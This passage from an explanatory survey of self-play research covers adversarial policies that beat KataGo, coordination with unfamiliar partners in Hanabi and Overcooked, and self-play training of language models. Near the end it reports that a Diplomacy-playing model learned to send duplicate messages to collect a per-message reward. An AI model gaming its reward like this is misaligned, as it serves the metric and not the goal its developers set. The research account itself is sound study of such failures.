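Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the runner then forgot how to deal with the normal blocker. Training against both opponents reduced the forgetting. The researchers then trained new adversaries against the improved runners, and these won at least as often as the first one had. The new adversaries won by tripping the runner, so the extra training may have made it harder to confuse but left it vulnerable to more ordinary attacks.

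### Superhuman Go programs

Bansal's robots were not especially skilled, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this on KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play and searches ahead before each move. Its search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines.

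Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used. It won 99.9% of games, but only against KataGo without search. The researchers then added a rule that prevented such passes and trained a second adversary, which leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures it. This adversary won 95.7% of games against KataGo with the rule at 4,096 visits, where KataGo plays far above human level, and 72% against KataGo without the rule at 10 million visits.

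This adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs can beat the adversary, so the three form a cycle. Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top account predicts few cycles among the strongest strategies. This cycle is consistent with that prediction because the adversary is a weak player overall, but it shows that one of the strongest programs can lose to a much weaker one.

The adversary could query KataGo's network during training, which a normal opponent cannot do. However, its strategy also worked against other Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

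Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences:

- **Training on known positions.** From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions with ring-shaped groups.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** The researchers trained KataGo against an adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and continued for nine rounds.
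- **A different network.** They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which applies small filters across the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. All the adversaries in the table capture ring-shaped groups.

| Program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
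| KataGo, December 2023, known positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, known positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped against attacks already used against the programs. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few per cent of games to the earlier adversaries. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing used for the defended program, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits. That adversary won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so more search gave some protection. Another adversary exploited a weakness that did not involve rings and beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits.

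To a human, the rings in these attacks look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against. The programs learned to handle particular versions but not the general idea. The convolutional network is an unlikely cause, because the vision transformer was vulnerable too. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent that chooses moves in the same way may never expose the mistake.

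Training can include very few examples of a rare type of position. KataGo's current run has about 106 million training games, according to its website. A type of position that arises in one game in a million would have come up about 106 times, while an adversary can try to create it in every game. Exploiters like those in AlphaStar's league might find such weaknesses during training. Tseng and colleagues suggest population methods such as PSRO but did not test them.

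In August 2026, KataGo began to switch its self-play to transformer networks, which are stronger and more efficient. The earlier vision transformer still had the weakness, so changing the architecture does not by itself remove it. The ratings on the website cannot show whether the new networks have it too, because the ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, which may all share the weakness.

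In July 2026, the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat the Go program KataGo 2–1 in a three-game match, as 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. Shin received a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. In the second game, Shin protected the lead with solid play and won by 4.5 points, so KataGo made up most of the head start.

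In August, the former world champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can beat the best Go programs by playing chaotic, foolish-looking moves, even after giving them a nine-stone head start. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports this without game records, but the claim is consistent with the earlier experiments. Ke was describing a specific weakness, whereas Shin's match measured ordinary Go skill.

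### How two perfect teams can fail together

Partners have no reason to exploit each other, but they can still be incompatible. A convention, such as driving on the left, is a regular way of solving a coordination problem that has other possible solutions. It works as long as everyone follows it.

In one example game, two players receive the same reward. Player 1 sees a card, which is high or low with equal probability, and lights a red or a blue lamp. Player 2 sees only the lamp and either guesses the card or declines. The reward is 10 for a correct guess, −10 for a wrong guess, and 4 for declining.

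Suppose the agents in one training run learn to use red for high and blue for low, and the agents in another learn the opposite. Each pair scores 10 in every game. The table shows the results when the researchers swap partners.

| | Player 2 from run A | Player 2 from run B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 from run A** | 10 | −10 |
| **Player 1 from run B** | −10 | 10 |

The diagonal entries are self-play scores, and the others are cross-play scores. If every run picks one of the two codes at random, partners from different runs average 0, less than they would get by always declining, but this problem doesn't show up in the self-play scores.

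*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) describes 30 self-play runs on a tiny card game with two equally good conventions. Different runs learned different conventions, so players from separate runs could not rely on each other to follow the same one. The problem depends on the conventions being equally good. According to *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), the original version of this game has a single best policy, so the researchers had to make its payoffs symmetrical to create a coordination problem.

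### Hanabi and the removal of symmetries

The full version of the card game Hanabi is the standard test of coordination with unfamiliar partners. Players see everyone's cards except their own and must build five stacks, one per colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. They can help each other only with a limited number of hints about colour or rank. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example of a convention that self-play might produce, in which a hint of "blue" means that the partner should play the leftmost card, whatever its colour. Agents that use such conventions can reach superhuman scores together but still do badly with unfamiliar partners.

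*K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) calls these codes "arbitrary handshakes". Zero-shot coordination aims to avoid them so that independently trained agents can work together the first time they meet.

A method called Other-Play, from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), removes codes that depend on interchangeable labels. In a two-player game, it maximises

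average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ,

where J is the team's expected return and φ swaps labels that make no difference to the game. In the lamp game, φ swaps red and blue half the time. Any code then averages 0, so the agents learn to decline and earn 4 with any partner trained in the same way. They give up 6 points in self-play to gain 4 in cross-play.

Hanabi's five colours can be relabelled in 120 ways. Relabelling breaks any convention that gives "blue" a special meaning, but hints that truthfully describe a card still work. Other-Play greatly improved the cross-play scores of a strong existing method. Adding a prediction task that encouraged agents to act on reliable information about the cards also helped, and combining the two gave the highest cross-play score. More complicated networks tended to lower cross-play scores because separate runs found more varied strategies.

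Relabelling colours cannot resolve every disagreement. Any colour hint could mean "play your newest card" to one team and "play your oldest" to another. A later method, off-belief learning, therefore starts with a first level where agents take from a past action only what it literally reveals, and adds more interpretation at later levels (*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, 2026).

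Another solution is to agree on conventions in advance. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), coding agents write Hanabi policies for partners that all follow the same published set of human conventions. The policies must still handle partners that differ in tactics and risk-taking where the conventions leave a choice. The agents are told that the policy with the best self-play score may not be the best with other partners.

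### Overcooked and unfamiliar situations

In Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen. They put tomatoes in pots, wait for the soup to cook, fetch dishes and deliver the soup, and both receive the same reward. For *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), researchers ran self-play several times, saved copies of the agents from different stages of each run, and then trained a new agent with all these copies as partners. The separate runs provide partners with different habits, and the early copies stand in for less skilled partners.

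*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) questions whether failures in this game have much to do with conventions. The researchers expanded self-play to include situations an agent might encounter with an unknown partner, such as a kitchen left in a state that its own copy would never produce. This removed most of the difficulty. The agents had failed mainly because the situations were unfamiliar, not because their conventions were incompatible. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original game is a poor test of zero-shot coordination. In their new version, even experiencing every possible situation in training is not enough, and some tasks require partners to work out a shared convention while playing.

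*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) trained a single policy by self-play across randomly generated kitchens instead of with many partners. The policy did better in cross-play than policies trained with a population of partners, and cooperated better with people. The generator can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens. At the reported speed of 10 million steps a minute, spending even one step in each would take roughly 20,000 years, so the policy had to learn skills that carry over between kitchens. But varied kitchens also provide varied situations, which Gessler and colleagues found to be missing, so the result does not show that varied environments resolve a disagreement like the one in the lamp game, where both codes work equally well everywhere.

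Training against adversaries, the natural defence in Go, causes a problem in cooperative games because an agent rewarded for lowering its partner's score can ruin the game for both. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) calls this self-sabotage. The partner learns little from it, because no policy can score well with a teammate that plays to fail.

### Self-play drivers and human habits

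Drivers share the road with strangers and rely on conventions that rewards alone may not determine, such as who goes first at a narrow gap. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) cites GIGAFLOW as evidence that large-scale self-play can produce robust driving, but warns that agents trained this way can diverge from human norms. An agent rewarded for reaching its goal without crashing may accelerate unnaturally or swerve too sharply.

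Their method keeps self-play and adds a reference model, π_ref, which learned to predict recorded human driving. The policy π earns a small reward for each action that the model considers likely, and training also subtracts a penalty:

reward = task reward + α · log π_ref(a | s)

penalty = β · KL(π(· | o), π_ref(· | s))

The penalty works like the "magnet" in regularised self-play, but it pulls the policy towards human driving instead of random choice. The model takes the full state s of the scene as input, while each driver receives only its own observation o, which covers a 50-metre radius. Like a centralised critic, the model is needed only during training.

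The researchers tested the drivers on eight-second traffic scenes. The realism score compares simulated traffic with recorded traffic, and the distance is how far the simulated path is from the recorded path in the closest of several simulations.

| Method | Realism score | Distance from recorded path | Scenes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.710 | 12.7 m | 212 |
| Self-play with a simpler human reference | 0.716 | 12.3 m | 212 |
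| SPACeR | 0.741 | 4.1 m | 212 |
| Best imitation model (CAT-K) | 0.766 | 1.5 m | 22.5 |

SPACeR closed just over half the gap in realism between plain self-play and the best imitation model, with a network about one-fiftieth the size. Most of the gain came from the penalty. In a separate comparison with plain self-play, adding only the reward for likely actions increased the distance from 14.4 to 21.1 metres, while adding only the penalty reduced it to 4.1 metres.

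For example, if 60% of human drivers turn left at a junction and 40% turn right, an agent gets the highest likelihood reward by always turning left, but its penalty is zero only if it turns left 60% of the time.

Similarity to recordings is an imperfect measure of good driving. In one scene, the recorded car turned into a car park, and the simulated car scored lower because it drove straight on, even though it did so safely. A simulated car can also score higher by repeating errors in the recordings. Since no people took part, the tests do not show whether human drivers would find it easier to share a road with these agents.

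### "Superhuman skill" and "learned teamwork"

"Superhuman" usually describes average results against people who play in normal ways. KataGo is superhuman in that sense, although some versions lose most games to an adversary that amateurs can beat. Researchers making a stronger claim would also report how the finished agent does against an opponent trained specifically to beat it, and how much training that opponent needed. A failed attack would not prove that the agent has no weaknesses, since several defences in Go looked successful until someone trained a new adversary.

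For teamwork, the equivalent test is cross-play. The humanoid footballers of Liu and colleagues had only copies of themselves as teammates, so their passing may depend on habits that only a copy shares. Pairing players from the three separate populations and counting completed passes would test this. If completed passes dropped sharply, the original passing would still be real coordination, but it would rest on conventions the players had learned with one particular partner.

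A high cross-play score can also be misleading, because one strong player may be responsible for most of it. The same may have been true of the mixed human-agent teams in Capture the Flag.

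## Self-play with language models

In self-play, a language model receives a text description of the game and gives a reply that contains a move. The hide-and-seek agents started with random parameters, but a language model has already learned from a huge collection of human writing, including much of what people have written about strategy. If a strategy appears during self-play training, the model may have recalled it instead of discovering it. For example, the three-card game Kuhn poker has been in print since 1950, so a model that learns to bluff with the lowest card may be reproducing a strategy from the text it learned from earlier.

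### Comparison with the untrained model

If a language model uses a strategy just as often before self-play training as after it, self-play did not produce the strategy. Even when a strategy appears only after training, its origin is uncertain, because the original model may have encoded the relevant knowledge without using it.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu et al., 2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a trading game called Simple Negotiation. The table gives win rates against another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The last column gives the average win rate over three games not used in training.

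| Player | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn poker | Negotiation | Unfamiliar games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 24.5% | 31.3% | 8.2% | – |
| Untrained base model | 17.5% | 21.5% | 15.6% | 19.2% |
| Instruction-tuned model, no self-play | 52.7% | 48.5% | 46.2% | 66.1% |
| Base model after self-play | 54.3% | 53.9% | 33.2% | 71.8% |

The untrained model did worse than random play in two games. Its first self-play games of tic-tac-toe lasted 1.69 moves on average, but winning takes at least five, so invalid moves probably ended many of them. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, improved the model almost as much as self-play did. Much of the gain over the untrained model may therefore come from learning to reply in a usable form.

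The trained model also outperformed the untrained one on larger versions of the training games. It won 27.3% of tic-tac-toe games on a 5-by-5 board, compared with 5.5% for the untrained model, and 50.1% of games of five-card Kuhn poker, compared with 21.9%. Memorised moves are less useful in these versions, but general advice from books still applies, so a newly invented game with unfamiliar strategies would be a better test of whether the model can discover strategies itself.

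### One round of training

Training on a game with several turns works as follows:

1. A program describes the position in text and tells the model which side it is playing. If the game has hidden information, the program adds the past actions.
2. The same model plays both sides. On each turn it writes some reasoning and then a move, which the program extracts and carries out.
3. The program scores the outcome. In SPIRAL the winner receives 1 and the loser −1, and a draw gives 0.
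4. The learning algorithm assigns credit to each turn.
5. It subtracts the average result for that role, such as first or second player, to obtain an advantage.
6. It raises the probability of the words in replies with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one.

SPIRAL gives all of a player's turns in a game the same credit. It keeps a running average b for each role in each game, and updates it with every new result R:

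b ← 0.95·b + 0.05·R, and advantage = R − b.

Suppose a win earns a reward of 1 and a loss −1, and the first player wins 62% of games and loses the rest. Its average reward is 0.24, and the second player's is −0.24. Subtracting each player's own average gives a win an advantage of 0.76 for the first player and 1.24 for the second, for whom winning is harder. Without separate averages, training would favour whatever the first player wrote, just because it moved first. When Liu and colleagues removed the separate averages, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its score on maths tests fell from 35% to 12%.

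Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, also separate the roles, but they assign credit turn by turn. For turn k, the advantage is

(sum of rewards from turn k to the end) − (average of such sums over all turns by the same role).

In Mini Hanabi, a reduced version of the cooperative card game, both players receive a reward of 1 for each card they play correctly. If four turns bring rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1, the sums of the rewards from each turn onward are 2, 2, 1 and 1. Subtracting their average of 1.5 gives advantages of 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The last turn gets a negative advantage although it earned a point, because the first two turns had more reward still to come and raise the average.

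### Gains in games and reasoning tests

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model that could already reason in writing, on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Mini Hanabi. They report that it improved by 28.7% in Leduc Hold'em, a larger poker game, and by 22.9% in a harder version of Hanabi, though it had not trained on either.

Both groups also tested whether self-play improved reasoning outside games. SPIRAL reports averages over eight tests, mostly in mathematics and science. It compares self-play with training each model to imitate 25,000 games that a larger model had won.

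| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The three base models gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the last two, which had already learned to follow instructions or reason step by step, gained 2 or less. As in the games, self-play may have partly taught the base models habits that other training also teaches.

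MARSHAL's results cover seven tests in three settings. The model worked alone, debated with copies of itself, or cooperated with them.

| Self-play training | Alone | Debate | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.74 | 72.45 | 79.14 |
| SPIRAL | 63.75 | 73.41 | 80.05 |
| Tic-tac-toe only | 63.54 | 75.01 | 80.15 |
| Kuhn poker only | 61.38 | 74.54 | 81.54 |
| Mini Hanabi only | 62.05 | 73.70 | 81.54 |
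| All three games | 62.79 | 75.96 | 82.15 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that competitive games prepare a model for debate and cooperative games prepare it for cooperation. The debate results are consistent with this, but in the cooperative setting the model trained on Kuhn poker, a competitive game, did exactly as well as the one trained on Hanabi, a cooperative game. The largest gain on any one test in these two settings was 10 percentage points on the AIME mathematics contest, or three of its 30 problems.

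### Competition or more training

SPIRAL includes several comparisons that bear on the cause of the gains. All of them start from Qwen3-4B-Base and use the same eight tests.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| Kuhn poker against a fixed Mistral model | 29.6 |
| Kuhn poker against a fixed Gemini model | 33.4 |
| Imitation of Kuhn poker games | 37.4 |
| Kuhn poker by self-play | 43.4 |
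| Three games by self-play | 44.5 |
| Maths problems with checkable answers | 46.0 |
| Maths problems, then self-play | 47.9 |

Training against fixed opponents did not help, so more training is not enough by itself. Increasing the number of imitated games from 25,000 to 52,000, across all three types, made no difference either. Ordinary reinforcement learning on maths problems worked slightly better than self-play, so competition is not necessary for gains of this size. Self-play does have the advantage that nobody has to collect problems and answers.

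Training against fixed opponents may have failed because they were too strong at first. The model won none of its early games against Gemini, so the outcomes gave it little to learn from, whereas in self-play it won about half. Liu and colleagues interpret its later win rate of 62.5% against Gemini as learning to exploit that opponent, but general improvement would also raise the win rate.

MARSHAL similarly compares self-play with training against a fixed expert. A model trained on tic-tac-toe against the expert became better at tic-tac-toe than the self-play model but worse at most other games. A model trained this way on Kuhn poker scored exactly 0 in all five other games, which suggests it could no longer produce valid moves, a more basic failure than poor strategy.

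The Mini Hanabi model's results are the best evidence against competition as the cause of the gains. The game's two players share every reward, yet the model gained 1.3 points alone and 2.4 in the cooperative setting. Playing with a partner of equal ability may therefore matter more than having an opponent. Researchers could test this by training on the same game with opposed rewards and then with shared rewards, using the same number of matches.

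### Observation, belief and action

Researchers can ask a language model to explain its strategy, but they cannot ask a hide-and-seek agent. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested how closely such explanations match the model's internal activity and its moves. The study used Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B without training them on the games. The models played a larger version of Kuhn poker, repeated two-action games against an opponent with a fixed strategy, and The Chameleon, in which players try to identify the one person who does not know a secret word.

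In this study, a "belief" is an estimate of something hidden, such as the opponent's card. One estimate came from linear probes trained on the model's activity just before it chose a move, and another came from asking the model directly. The probes were more accurate for four of the five hidden quantities. The exception was the secret word, which required a cruder method than a trained probe.

A probe might do the inference itself instead of reading out what the model has already inferred. To check, the researchers trained an equally simple predictor on the raw game information. It nearly matched the probe at estimating how often the opponent chose each action, which requires little more than counting. But it was no better than chance at working out the equilibrium or which of two types the opponent was. The probe did clearly better on both, so the model had already done part of the inference.

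These internal estimates became less reliable as a game went on. If one type of opponent plays A 28% of the time and another plays it 63%, then by Bayes' rule each A should multiply the odds of the second type by 0.63/0.28 = 2.25. Early in a game the models' estimates changed by about the right amount, but later they changed too little. By round 10 of the two-action games, the correlation between actual and correct changes had fallen to less than half its initial value.

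The models also made poor use of their estimates. In about 95% of the two-action games, the best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. This figure counts even tiny improvements, so the size of the loss is more informative. Llama's play achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random choice. One cause was a preference for the letter A. Llama often gave the better action a probability above 90% when it was called A, but a much lower probability when it was called B. After the researchers swapped the labels, Llama's preference shifted to the action now called A.

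Sobotka and colleagues also changed the internal estimates directly by adding the probe's direction to the model's activity. In the two-action games, this moved the model's choices towards the expected ones in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. The estimates therefore influence the moves, but only weakly.

Newer models did better. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing before answering, showed little preference for particular letters. GPT-5.4 mini, tested without written reasoning, played nearly as well as its stated beliefs allowed when there were two actions. Following those beliefs would have earned it more in 8.5% of trials with two actions and 28.1% with three.

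Inferring a model's strategy from what it says can go wrong in two ways. The model's answer may be less accurate than the information in its network, and even an accurate answer may have little to do with the move. For example, a model that chose option A because of the option's label could still explain the choice by the opponent's past behaviour.

In one example from MARSHAL, the Hanabi model responded to a partner's hint by writing, "Maybe they want me to play this card", which Yuan and colleagues treat as recognition of the partner's intention. People who write about Hanabi use similar sentences, so the model may have picked up the phrase without basing its move on it. Researchers could test this by changing the hint, or replacing the sentence with its opposite, and checking whether the move changes. The dependence may be stronger than in the open models that Sobotka and colleagues tested,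 because those had to answer with a single letter, while MARSHAL's model writes its reasoning first.

### Searching thousands of Diplomacy games

In the board game Diplomacy, seven powers negotiate, form alliances and fight over Europe. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied two training runs of the model Qwen3-235B-A22B, one successful and one not. Each run had 3,200 games, far too many to read, so the researchers searched for changes in behaviour in two ways:

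- **Summaries.** One language model summarised a sample of games and then each stage of training. Another used these summaries to suggest what had changed.
- **Features.** A separate model, Gemma 3, read the transcripts. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many features with only a few active at once, tagged the text. The researchers looked for features that became more or less common during training, and language models described them and grouped related ones.

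The features describe what the trained model wrote. They do not come from its own internal activity.

Three developers of the training environment rated the descriptions. Language models then judged which of two short excerpts came from later in training, with and without a description to help them.

| Source of description | Rated worth exploring | Rated clear enough to apply | Significantly helped the AI judges |
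|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 86% | 3 of 14 |
| Single features | 63% | 72% | 9 of 20 |
| Grouped features | 85% | 83% | 26 of 29 |

The experts liked the summaries best, but the summaries helped the judges least. However, the judges' test was flawed. For a behaviour said to increase, the researchers picked a late excerpt that contained it and an early excerpt at random, so a judge who followed the description would tend to be right even if the behaviour had not become more common. When both excerpts were chosen at random, features and summaries gave similar average gains, about 7 to 8 points, but the researchers did not report grouped features separately.

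In another test, 32 people judged excerpts with and without descriptions. Without a description, they were right 48% of the time, about chance. Eight of the 18 descriptions improved their accuracy and ten lowered it. The table shows some of the largest effects.

| Described change during training | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| More claims to territory and spheres of influence | +52 |
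| More hostility towards Germany | +41 |
| More imperial titles and grand rhetoric | +35 |
| More diplomacy in foreign languages | −28 |
| Fewer early eliminations | −28 |
| Fewer problems with submitting orders | −48 |

Some excerpts for the foreign-language description contained no foreign language, so the description misled people. Early elimination is hard to recognise in a short passage. The individual figures are uncertain because there were only 277 responses, but they show that a description that sounds useful can make people's judgements worse.

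The search also found unexpected behaviour. The reward included 0.02 for each message sent while armies were moving, and the model learned to exploit this by sending duplicates. The habit then seems to have spread to its diary entries, which it also began to duplicate, although this earned nothing. In the unsuccessful run, the model never learned to use the command that ends a phase of the game. A feature linked to this command separated the two runs at step 6, three steps before their rewards diverged.

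Finally, Yan and colleagues gave an untrained model a list of ten behaviours found in the search, with example messages. Its average score as France rose 14.2%, from 38.20 to 43.65. The study describes ten games with the list and ten without, but its reported p-value of 0.006 fits 20 games in each group. With ten, the same averages and spreads give a p-value just above 0.05. If the gain is real, a prompt can bring out at least some of the behaviour that training rewarded, which suggests the model already had these abilities and training made it use them more often.
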